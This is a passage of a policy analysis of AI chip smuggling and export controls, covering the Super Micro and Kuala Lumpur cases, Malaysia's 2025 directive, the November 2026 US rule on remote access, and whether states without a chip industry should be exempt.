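Singapore drew particular attention because customers there accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter of 2024, second only to the United States. Yet products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, the minister Tan See Leng told Parliament in February 2025. The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* gives both figures.

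The gap exists because Nvidia's accounts record where it sends its bills. A multinational company can have its Singapore office pay for chips that Nvidia's suppliers deliver to a data centre elsewhere. This is an ordinary way to organise purchasing, so the difference between 22 per cent and 1 per cent is not an estimate of smuggling.

Billing figures could also miss the servers in the Aperia case. Aperia bought from server manufacturers, so Nvidia's customer would have been Dell or Super Micro, wherever they paid for the chips. Nvidia also breaks down its revenue by where customers are headquartered. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8 per cent of revenue, in the quarter to July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). That figure would still leave out sales to a Singaporean company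 secretly buying for a Chinese one.

The gap does matter for enforcement, because customs officers in Singapore cannot inspect chips that a company there buys but that never enter the country. Singapore's brokering rules would seldom help, because they apply to chips only after an official warning or when a weapons use is known or suspected.

### The $2.5 billion Super Micro case

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert American servers to China. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors described as a broker and "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant, and prosecutors have not publicly identified the company in Southeast Asia that bought the servers.

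The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the start of the scheme to about October 2023. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors say that workers repacked servers in unmarked boxes before shipping them to China, and that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025. The larger figure is the value of the company's purchases. The smaller one covers only a few weeks, and comes to about a fifth of the purchases:

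510 ÷ 2,500 ≈ 20 per cent.

Unmarked boxes were a sensible precaution, and one that the Khan network had neglected with SCOPE's parts.

Prosecutors say that in December 2025, Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working "dummy" servers to deceive a Commerce Department officer who was coming to inspect it. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them to the dummies. The real servers had already gone to China. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with a delivery list would have found no discrepancy, which is why some researchers want chips that can confirm their own location.

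Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. His sentencing is due on 8 September 2027 (UA.News, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and Chang is a fugitive. In August 2026 Super Micro said an independent review had found that its current senior managers did not know about the scheme.

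Sun's plea makes this the best-supported of the diversion cases, although it does not prove what Liaw or Chang knew. If the prosecution is right about all three men, people connected with the seller helped produce the false papers. The manufacturer's questions about the end user then offer little protection, because the people answering them have inside help.

### The 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport

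On 5 June 2026, Malaysian customs officers opened a consignment in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that the servers had been flown in from one Asian country, were bound for another, and were listed in the paperwork as computer components. When the customs department announced the seizure on 26 June, it said it was still investigating and did not name either country, the chips' maker or the syndicate it suspected.

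The department valued the servers at RM52.92 million, including duties and taxes, or about $13 million. Each was therefore worth

52,920,000 ÷ 72 = RM735,000,

or about $180,000. The consignment was worth roughly four times SCOPE's whole contract for centrifuge parts, before allowing for inflation. Smugglers can afford to fly such cargo, so an officer may have hours to find it where the *BBC China* took weeks.

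The seizure shows that officers can and do open goods in a Malaysian free zone. In 2002 a similar description on SCOPE's parts would probably have passed. But the seizure is weaker evidence that Malaysia's new chip rules work, because a false description is normally a customs offence whatever the box contains. Officers may have needed only ordinary customs law.

Malaysian police have been investigating since April 2025, when they received American allegations that traders were diverting AI chips through the country. The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) reports that the trade ministry (MITI) is leading the investigation under the Strategic Trade Act, and that the police, central bank, tax authority and customs are also involved. They are examining whether smugglers used Malaysia as a transit hub and whether local companies acted as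 fronts. In November 2026, the home minister described the case as very complex and did not say whether the evidence supported the allegations.

Unlike the SCOPE investigation, this one has a suitable law to work with, and because the tax authority and central bank are involved, investigators can trace payments as well as servers.

### Malaysia's Directive No. 1/2025

The trade ministry issued Directive No. 1/2025 on 14 July 2025, three months after the police investigation began. Anyone who plans to export AI chips from Malaysia, or to transship or transit them through the country, must notify the ministry at least 30 days beforehand if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips will be used for a "restricted activity". The ministry then decides whether the shipment may go ahead and whether it needs a permit.

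The directive covers roughly the same chips as the American rules. Its entry 3U090 mirrors the American entry 3A090, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, and leaves out chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not for data centres. The ministry's press statement referred to chips of American origin, but the directive is not limited to them.

The directive's legal basis may be too narrow to cover most chip smuggling. The ministry relied on the catch-all clause in section 12 of the 2010 act, which covers activities that support weapons of mass destruction or the missiles and other systems that deliver them, and deals with anyone engaged in such work. Most of the demand for smuggled chips is probably unrelated to such weapons. A Malaysian trader who supplies a Chinese internet company with chips to train a chatbot may have no duty to notify anyone. Baker McKenzie also doubts how far the directive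 will reach exports for ordinary AI uses.

The clause does fit some cases. AI chips can help a laboratory simulate a nuclear explosion or design a missile, and a trader who suspects this use has to report it. The clause also covers dealing with someone engaged in weapons work, so a supplier to a Chinese institute that helps develop nuclear missiles would apparently have to notify the ministry even if the institute wanted the chips for translating documents. But many of the university buyers that C4ADS identified have looser ties to the defence industry, and a connection with a maker of radios or trucks would not trigger the duty to report.

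The directive has more force once a trader gives notice. A permit application must include a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin and the manufacturer's export classification, so Malaysia will consider a permit for an American chip only if the US government has already approved the sale. This suits a country with few specialists in the subject, because Malaysian officials do not have to judge whether a Chinese buyer is dangerous, but it also gives another government part of the decision.

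The directive therefore imposes strict requirements on a trader who admits a suspicion but almost none on a trader who has no suspicion. SCOPE's managers avoided forming suspicions by not asking what their parts were for, and a chip trader could try the same. Prosecutors could argue that an order for hundreds of servers from a buyer with no data centre gave the trader reasonable grounds for suspicion. They would still have to connect that suspicion with weapons of mass destruction, when the obvious suspicion is that the servers are for commercial AI.

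Malaysia could solve this by adding the chips to its list of strategic items. Every export, transshipment and transit would then need a permit, whatever the chips were for. But that would burden a large legitimate electronics trade and openly commit Malaysia to an American policy aimed at China. The catch-all clause let the government respond to Washington within months without making that commitment, which may be why it chose the clause despite its poor fit.

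### How many chips get through

The C4ADS study of September 2026 is useful because it starts from trade records rather than criminal cases. Its researchers combined Chinese government records and corporate data with trade data from Southeast Asia. They identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or on average

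13,400,000 ÷ 50 = $268,000.

Each shipment would contain one or two servers if they were worth as much as those seized in Kuala Lumpur. The total value is about the same as that of the single seizure there.

C4ADS has good reason to consider its figures almost certainly too low, since its researchers counted only chips that the records mentioned explicitly. That count would have missed the consignment in Kuala Lumpur, which was marked "computer components", and any other shipment whose sender lied on the form. Because the method finds only traders who were careless or thought they had nothing to hide, it confirms that the route exists but cannot measure how much moves along it.

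The sums in the known cases also measure different things, so adding them together would not give a total.

| Evidence | Sum | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS trade data | $13.4 million | 50 recorded shipments, 2023–25 | Research finding |
| Kuala Lumpur airport | About $13 million | 72 servers seized in June 2026 | Investigation announced, no suspects named |
| Singapore fraud case | About $390 million | Servers sent on to Malaysia | Five people and six companies charged |
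| Super Micro case | About $2.5 billion | Purchases by one company, 2024–25 | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges, one is a fugitive |

Independent estimates of the total have very wide ranges. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The 56 chips that C4ADS found at Chinese universities cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price the median would be worth

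140,000 × 30,000 = $4.2 billion.

The Super Micro case gives some idea of which part of the range is plausible. If prosecutors are right that $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks of 2025, then at the same price the servers held about

510,000,000 ÷ 30,000 = 17,000 chips.

The real number may be smaller, because a server also contains processors, memory and other parts. Even so, one buyer could have moved more chips in those weeks than the low estimate of 10,000 for all buyers in 2024. The two periods are different, but that estimate now looks too low. There is much less evidence against the upper end of the range.

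### What the November 2026 licence rule changes

Under the new American rule, a company in Singapore or Malaysia can no longer count on receiving restricted chips without a licence and deciding later where to send them. BIS reviews each application individually, considering national security, how well the country's export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with American enforcement. If Malaysia improved its controls, Malaysian buyers could therefore get more chips. The UAE improved its controls for a similar reason, when it wanted foreign companies to supply its nuclear reactors.

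Singapore has prosecuted more people over diverted chips than Malaysia has, but its policy is not to enforce another country's unilateral controls, and BIS could count that against Singaporean companies. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

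The rules may cost Nvidia little in the short term. Kress told investors that they would not reduce revenue, because demand for the company's newest chips exceeds supply. If so, Nvidia could turn away a questionable buyer in Southeast Asia and sell the same chips to someone else. Its board set up a committee in November to oversee compliance with export controls.

Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the new licence for chips they use in the five countries. Instead, the exporter must report the shipments to BIS each month, listing the quantity, product, destination, buyer and buyer's parent company. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose the AI chips they import and the power they use. If the two governments compared their records, they could find chips that left the United States for a Malaysian data centre and never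 arrived. But a trader who only keeps servers in a warehouse until the next flight would have nothing to disclose under the Malaysian plan, because the trader runs no data centre.

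## Renting computing power in a third country

A company that runs a data centre can serve Chinese customers without sending any chips to China. It imports the servers lawfully, installs them in Malaysia or Indonesia, and rents out their computing power over the internet, an arrangement lawyers call remote access. The customer typically rents capacity in another company's data centre and receives no hardware, software or technology, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

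The customer opens an account, uploads its data and programs, and runs them on the provider's chips, perhaps for weeks. It then downloads the result, such as a trained AI model. The chips don't have to cross another border after they reach the data centre. BIS used to advise companies that its export rules did not cover this service, because the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

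### Who can see a rental

A customs officer can inspect the servers when they arrive but does not see how they are used afterwards. Even when customers carry their data in by hand, an officer who searches their luggage will find ordinary storage devices. In March 2025 Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data for building AI models in data centres there. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) covered the government's response.

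The company that rents out the chips knows much more.

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Customs officer | Servers entering or leaving the country | Anything about their use |
| Electricity supplier | How much power the site draws | Who the customers are |
| Data-centre operator | The customer's name and payments, the number of chips in use, and when | Who really owns the customer, or what a model is for |
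| Chipmaker | The buyer, and the chips' location if they have tracking software | Who is renting them |

A customer that keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks is more likely to be training a large model than running a website. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) advises operators to log who used their systems, when, and from where. But the customer may be a reseller or a shell company, and it can disguise its location.

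Power use is another clue, because a large AI data centre, unlike a secret enrichment plant, needs too much electricity to hide easily.

### Megaspeed and INF Tech

Megaspeed International is a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips. C4ADS estimates that it imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Other accounts date the company's founding to 2023, so it probably made all the purchases after that. Bloomberg found from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that the purchases amounted to about 136,000 chips, according to Thairath Online, a Thai news site. That is close to the median estimate of 140,000 for all AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, so renting could matter as much as smuggling.

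Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company, which *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* (Tom's Hardware) identifies as 7Road. It also reports that the Chinese government helped finance Megaspeed. According to *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (The New York Times), a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products. Most came from the American branch of a Chinese company that the United States had already sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military.

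There are two suspicions about what happened to the chips. The first is that Megaspeed rents them to Chinese companies. Bloomberg names Alibaba as a customer, and The New York Times found that the data centres appeared to serve customers in China remotely. The Times said this was "not necessarily illegal", but could be if Megaspeed had acted on a Chinese company's behalf.

The second suspicion is that some of the chips went to China themselves. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office relays a report that American officials found chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Chips in boxes cannot serve a remote customer, but they may only have been waiting for installation. A better test would be to compare the company's imports with the power it uses. If each chip draws about a kilowatt, all of them together would need

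136,000 × 1 kW = 136 megawatts,

before cooling. If the sites drew much less than that, many of the chips would have to be idle or somewhere else.

Ownership matters because US rules bar companies with a Chinese parent from buying restricted chips without a licence, wherever they plan to use them. C4ADS says only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. According to the senator's letter, most of Megaspeed's executives were based in China, including the chief executive, a Singaporean living in Shanghai. This raises questions about who runs the company but does not prove that it has a Chinese parent.

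MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, reports that Megaspeed rejects the allegations and says it follows all applicable regulations, including American export controls. It also reports that Nvidia found no evidence of diversion and said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that its services were permitted. Nvidia was not a neutral judge, because it had sold billions of dollars' worth of chips that ended up with Megaspeed.

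The Indonesian case is simpler because nobody needs to guess who the customer was. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian company. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes the arrangement as legal. The chips were in 32 server racks, and a rack of this type holds 72, so the count is

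32 × 72 = 2,304.

INF Tech could not have bought those chips for its own offices in Shanghai.

### American law before November 2026

In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the rule did not expressly say whether this covered chips whose computing power a Chinese company would only rent. Companies generally assumed it did not, and imports of AI chips into Southeast Asia grew quickly.

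In May 2025, BIS announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule and issued a policy statement on training AI models. Under the statement, a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would train a model for a Chinese company and that the model would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Like Malaysia's chip directive, the statement therefore did not cover most commercial AI. BIS also published a list of warning signs, such as a data centre without enough power or cooling for the servers it had ordered.

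Congress tried to settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act. According to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports, issue licences for it and impose penalties. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that its definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow.

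The bill had not passed the Senate by mid-November (Mint, *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*). In early December, several lawmakers wanted to attach this and other chip proposals to the annual defence bill (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends. A weaker proposal from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily (NewKerala, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

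### The rule on rented computing power

BIS acted without waiting for Congress. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule of 19 November, requires a licence for chips if the seller knows they are going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world and also covers customers from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo.

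The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, the measure that BIS also uses to define restricted chips. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

INF Tech's rental of 2,300 Blackwell chips would be about three times this threshold even if each chip were no more powerful than an H100.

BIS adds together the sites that an operator runs as a single system, so the operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among them. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of three unrelated operators. Splitting the chips this way would be inconvenient for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would matter less for running finished models.

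The rule also covers chips already in place. A data centre needs a licence from BIS to start renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The rule makes an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online retailers, but companies using the exception must file a report.

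Sellers have to find out about their customers' customers. The National Law Review reports that BIS expects them to keep records of the data centre's own checks, including whether any of its customers have Chinese owners. If the data centre will not provide the information, BIS presumes the seller knew of the prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). SCOPE's managers could say that they never asked what their parts were for, but under this rule a seller that does not ask is in a worse position than one that does.

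BIS also claims that some rentals were never allowed. In its view, the 2023 rule already covered chips if a Chinese company was their main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to one Chinese company. The rental amounts to

600 × 15,800 ≈ 9.5 million TPP,

which is below the new threshold, but the company is using 60 per cent of the total. A data centre with 10,000 H100s that rents out 4,000 would pass the older test and fail the new one.

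Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past rentals contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that supplying computing capacity was outside its rules. WilmerHale adds that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The rule is probably easier to defend legally when it restricts sales of new chips, since BIS has long licensed goods according to how the buyer will use them. Requiring a foreign company to get permission before it rents chips it already owns to a customer is much closer to regulating a service.

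### Approved companies in the UAE

In the UAE, the United States has relied mainly on approving particular companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. The department said it would monitor compliance but gave few details of how.

The United States went further in July 2026 by letting the Emirati government and approved companies import AI chips without a licence, according to Freifeld (2026) in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*. The approved companies include G42, its cloud-computing business Core42, and American companies in the UAE such as Amazon, Apple and xAI. Hawkins (2026) notes in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* that the change also covers technology for producing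 oil and gas.

The Commerce Department's reasons were largely diplomatic and commercial. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's role during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. These may be good reasons to trust an ally, but they provide little evidence of how carefully Emirati data centre operators check their customers.

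BIS also promised to "favorably review" applications for chips involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule and its security risks.

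Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence. Holland & Knight explains that the exception in the November rule covers only transactions in which all the parties are preapproved. A seller can check the parties against a list before shipping. The worldwide limit on renting to Chinese companies appears to apply to approved companies too, since BIS has provided no general exception to it. G42 could therefore import chips without a licence but would need one to rent a thousand H100s to a Chinese company.

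It is harder to check how chips are used after delivery. BIS can attach conditions to a licence for a particular sale, as it did in January 2026 for H200s sold to China. According to Morrison Foerster, those sales require customer checks, and the licences place restrictions on renting the chips to users from eight places, including Iran, North Korea and Russia. When an approved company needs no licence, BIS cannot set new terms for each shipment and has to rely on the original approval, the general rules and the company's records.

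### The host state and the supplier

A rented cluster of chips stays where it is, so Malaysian or Emirati officials can visit it months later, ask for the customer records and order the operator to disconnect a customer. They have far more time to act than customs officers had with the centrifuge parts that passed through Dubai.

However, disconnecting a customer stops only future use. A company that has finished training a model can download it within hours and run it elsewhere, much as Libya could keep the centrifuge drawings it received on compact disks. The November rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

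Suppliers have more influence over an AI data centre than Khan's suppliers had over their customers. A metal trader had little influence over a buyer after delivery, whereas a cloud company needs repairs and software, and will want newer chips in a few years. Nvidia has begun to use this influence. It has indicated that it will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, Mint reports, and it will require some foreign cloud companies to use software that tracks where their chips are. Landlords can also act, as Bain Capital's data-centre business did when it removed Megaspeed as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware.

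This influence is strongest over companies like G42 that expect to keep buying for years, and much weaker over a company set up to serve one large customer, which can close when the contract ends. Location tracking does little to expose a forbidden rental, because the chips are where they should be. Most of what a supplier knows about the renters comes from the operator, who may have reason to lie.

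Someone independent therefore has to check the operator's records, and the host government is in the best position to do it. American officials need Malaysia's consent to search a data centre there, while Malaysian authorities can search it themselves and obtain bank records and electricity bills. But they may struggle to find out who owns a customer. In Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, the researcher Gerald Mako describes chains of holding companies in places such as the British Virgin Islands, and argues that many governments in the region lack the expertise, rather than the will, to trace them.

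Malaysia's 2025 directive does not cover rentals, because the chips stay in the country, and the disclosures Malaysia plans to require from data centres do not include customers. Malaysia could require operators to record their largest customers and who owns them. The extra cost should be modest, since American suppliers now have to ask for much the same information.

If a host government refuses to cooperate, the United States can put pressure on it by withholding chips from the whole country. That would also punish honest operators, and it would do little about chips that have already arrived. Megaspeed imported enough chips to fill several large data centres, and refusing to sell it more would not stop those chips from running.

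## Should a state without a chip industry be exempt?

A government that asks to be exempt from AI chip controls may want its companies to import chips without an American licence, which would remove a check before the chips leave the supplier. Or it may want no duty to police its own ports, trading companies and data centres, on the grounds that a country that makes no chips has nothing to control. That would remove a check after the chips arrive. For most of 2026, Malaysian companies could generally import AI chips without an American licence, but Malaysian law already restricted some onward shipments.

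### The argument against an exemption

The history of the Khan network suggests an argument against both kinds:

1. Smugglers prefer routes on which officials are unlikely to catch them.
2. A state can serve as a route even if it has no industry that makes the controlled goods.
3. Smugglers divert AI chips in much the same way as the network diverted centrifuge parts.
4. Exempting states because they make no chips would therefore give smugglers new routes.

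The conclusion follows only if the exemption removes a check that would have worked. In 2007, Fitzpatrick said that many countries still had no laws on trade in nuclear-related goods, that even more had not yet implemented controls, and that only a handful enforced them with thorough investigations and strict penalties. Whatever their formal duties, many states were therefore exempt in practice, and a written exemption would have changed little there.

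### What a safer route is worth

An invented example shows how much a smuggler could gain from an exemption. Suppose he has a consignment of chips worth $10 million. On the direct route, customs officers have a 20 per cent chance of seizing it. He could also send it through an exempt country, where the chance is only 2 per cent but the extra freight costs $100,000. The expected cost of each route is

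direct: 10,000,000 × 0.20 = $2,000,000

through the exempt country: 10,000,000 × 0.02 + 100,000 = $300,000.

The detour saves him $1.7 million on average. Now suppose the exempt country introduces controls and the chance of seizure there rises to 10 per cent. The detour then costs

10,000,000 × 0.10 + 100,000 = $1,100,000,

which is still $900,000 less than the direct route. The chance would have to reach 19 per cent before the two routes cost the same. Modest controls in the middle country would not send the smuggler back to the direct route, but they might make the whole deal unprofitable. If he expected to earn $1 million from the consignment, he would make money at 2 per cent and lose it at 10.

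Fitzpatrick likewise argues that controls on the supply of nuclear goods work by raising costs and risks until most suppliers no longer find the trade worthwhile. But he also reports that the buyers' agents often paid up to 50 per cent above the market price. At a 50 per cent premium, our smuggler would earn $5 million and could afford either route.

The higher risk matters more when a smuggler ships repeatedly, because one seizure can expose the whole operation. If he sends ten consignments and the risk is the same each time, the chance that officers catch at least one is

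at 2 per cent: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

at 10 per cent: 1 − 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

The seizure from the *BBC China* stopped only a small part of Libya's order, but it helped bring down the whole network.

The example leaves out some things that real smugglers care about. Khan had an old university friend in Turkey and experienced engineers in South Africa, and those connections probably mattered more to him than the exact risk of seizure.

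The evidence from chip smuggling is only suggestive. BIS saw Chinese companies using third countries to obtain restricted goods, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), and responded in October 2023 by widening its licence requirement. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) puts the number of countries covered at 43. Singapore and Malaysia were not among them. The Super Micro scheme began around then, and the alleged fraud at Aperia a month later.

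The smugglers may have chosen countries that the new rule left out. But the same rule restricted less powerful chips, some of which China had been buying legally, so demand for smuggled chips probably rose everywhere. Smugglers also used Vietnam, which was on the list. C4ADS found restricted chips passing through it to China between 2023 and 2025.

### Countries that would have been exempt

The second premise has the best support. When Libya placed its main order, only three of the 13 states that the IAEA later named were enriching uranium: Germany, Japan and Pakistan. South Africa had closed its plants. An exemption for states with no enrichment industry would have covered

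10 ÷ 13 ≈ 77 per cent

of the states in the supply chain. Those ten include Malaysia and the UAE.

A similar exemption for chips would depend on what counts as a chip industry. Malaysia packages and tests chips for foreign companies, and Singapore has factories that make less advanced chips. Neither country would be exempt if that work counts, but nearly every country would be if only the production of advanced AI chips counts, because Taiwan makes most of them.

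The narrow definition would exempt Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Fulcrum reports that in May 2026 American authorities publicly linked a Bangkok company to the alleged diversion of Nvidia-powered servers worth billions of dollars to Chinese companies. The company had ties to Thailand's national AI programme. A government can evidently have AI ambitions, and a reason to want chips, even if its country doesn't make them.

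### How chips differ from centrifuge parts

The third premise is true of the basic method, since both trades used an intermediate buyer, a false account of the end user and new shipping papers. But the goods differ in ways that affect how risky an exemption would be.

| | Centrifuge parts | AI chips | Effect on the case for an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Many small workshops that the network could replace | A few designers, with most production in Taiwan | Stronger, because suppliers can do more of the checking |
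| Recognition | Often needed a specialist | Servers usually carry a model name and serial number | Weaker, because ordinary officers can identify them |
| Transport | Weeks by sea | Hours by air | Weaker, because any country with a busy airport can be a route |
| Honest uses | Almost none for a finished part | Most uses | Stronger, because controls get in the way of more legitimate trade |
| Partial deliveries | Of little use without the rotors | Each server works without the others | Weaker, because small leaks still help the buyer |
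| Use from abroad | Impossible | Possible by renting | Weaker, because a host can help without re-exporting anything |

Libya's other P2 centrifuge parts were useless without rotors, so stopping one type of part was enough to hold up the entire plant. By contrast, a Chinese laboratory that receives half the servers it ordered can switch them on the same day. It may not be able to train the largest models with them, but it can run existing models or do research.

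### The case for an exemption

Eight of the 13 states on the IAEA's list belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so agreeing to the group's rules did not keep a country out of the network. But South Africa's law at least allowed it to prosecute Wisser, so this does not show that a country without rules is safe.

But the high number of NSG members weakens the argument against exemptions. If controlled countries rarely catch anything, smugglers have little reason to detour through an exempt one, so an exemption is most dangerous when other countries enforce their rules well. In the invented example, a direct route with a 3 per cent risk of seizure would cost $300,000, the same as the detour, and the exemption would make no difference.

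The hubs were also trading or industrial economies. Malaysia had capable machine shops, Dubai had a huge port, and none of the main hubs was among the world's poorest countries. A landlocked state with few factories and little air traffic could not have replaced any of them, so it might be reasonable to exempt such a state from some duties.

How useful a state without a chip industry is to smugglers depends on what they need. Making precision parts takes a skilled workforce, but chips arrive finished, and moving a few servers takes only a warehouse and a cargo flight. Front companies need even less. Fitzpatrick reports that Hempel, the heavy-water trader, set up companies as far afield as Liberia, then one of the world's poorer countries, to hide where his shipments came from.

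Intelligence, rather than routine customs work, led to the seizure of the *BBC China*'s cargo. The US Senate recently passed a bill that would likewise rely on tips to uncover chip smuggling. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected because of their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days if it found a report credible. The sponsor's office said reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each.

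Singapore's police could follow up the anonymous complaint about Aperia because they had a fraud law, trained investigators and access to company records. An exempt state that received the same complaint might have no power to open the boxes. The case is a good reason to prefer a law that lets officers act on tips over one that makes them inspect every shipment, but not a reason to have no law.

Control at the source is much more promising for chips than it was for centrifuges, because Khan could replace one workshop with another, whereas smugglers have no substitute for Nvidia. The American rule of November 2026 also controls factories in a way that was not possible for aluminium centrifuge casings. Holland & Knight explains that chipmakers and packaging companies anywhere in the world need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status.

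Even so, a supplier usually knows only its first customer. It needs someone in the host country who can check what happened to the goods, and an exemption would leave nobody responsible for checking. Control at the source therefore justifies fewer inspections by the host country, but the supplier still needs that country's cooperation.

The hardest objection to answer is that a government that declines to enforce American chip controls breaks no international promise comparable to those on nuclear weapons. Libya had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to seek nuclear weapons, and since 2004 UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has obliged every state to control related goods. No treaty restricts the sale of AI chips to China, and no UN resolution calls on Malaysia to help restrict it. The American controls serve American security, and the United States changes them often.

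The United States can give a host country a reason to cooperate by offering chips or threatening to withhold them, but this doesn't oblige the country to do so. Fulcrum warns that Southeast Asian governments that lean too far towards American demands could alienate Beijing and lose a major source of investment in data centres. A host can avoid some of this risk by punishing false declarations and requiring accurate company records, whoever the customer is. Those rules also protect its own banks and tax office, and they don't commit it to another country's policy on China. However, they don't stop a trader from openly sending chips to China.

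### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 13 January 2025, was the closest any government has come to testing these choices. The law firm Gibson Dunn described its purpose in the title of a client note, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). Exports of advanced chips to any country would need a licence, but many buyers could use exceptions or draw on a fixed allowance for their country.

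BIS put 18 close partners in "Tier 1", where buyers would have had fairly free access to chips. Countries under an American arms embargo remained largely shut out, and most of the rest of the world fell in between. For this middle group, Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes country allocations and limits on how many chips approved data-centre companies could receive. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), the review of an export depended on the destination's sensitivity, the amount of computing power and the security terms the recipient had accepted.

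The tiers had little to do with whether a country made chips. New Zealand, which makes no advanced chips, was in Tier 1, while Israel, Singapore and Malaysia were not, despite their chip industries. BIS placed countries mainly by how far it trusted their governments. That trust is a better guide to diversion than the presence of a chip industry, but it is far from perfect. Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Spain were all in Tier 1, and the IAEA lists all five among the countries that supplied Libya's P2 order.

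There was also an exception for small orders, called Low Processing Performance. The White House said at the time that orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips would need no licence and would not count towards a country's allowance. At $30,000 a chip, such an order would be worth

1,700 × 30,000 = $51 million.

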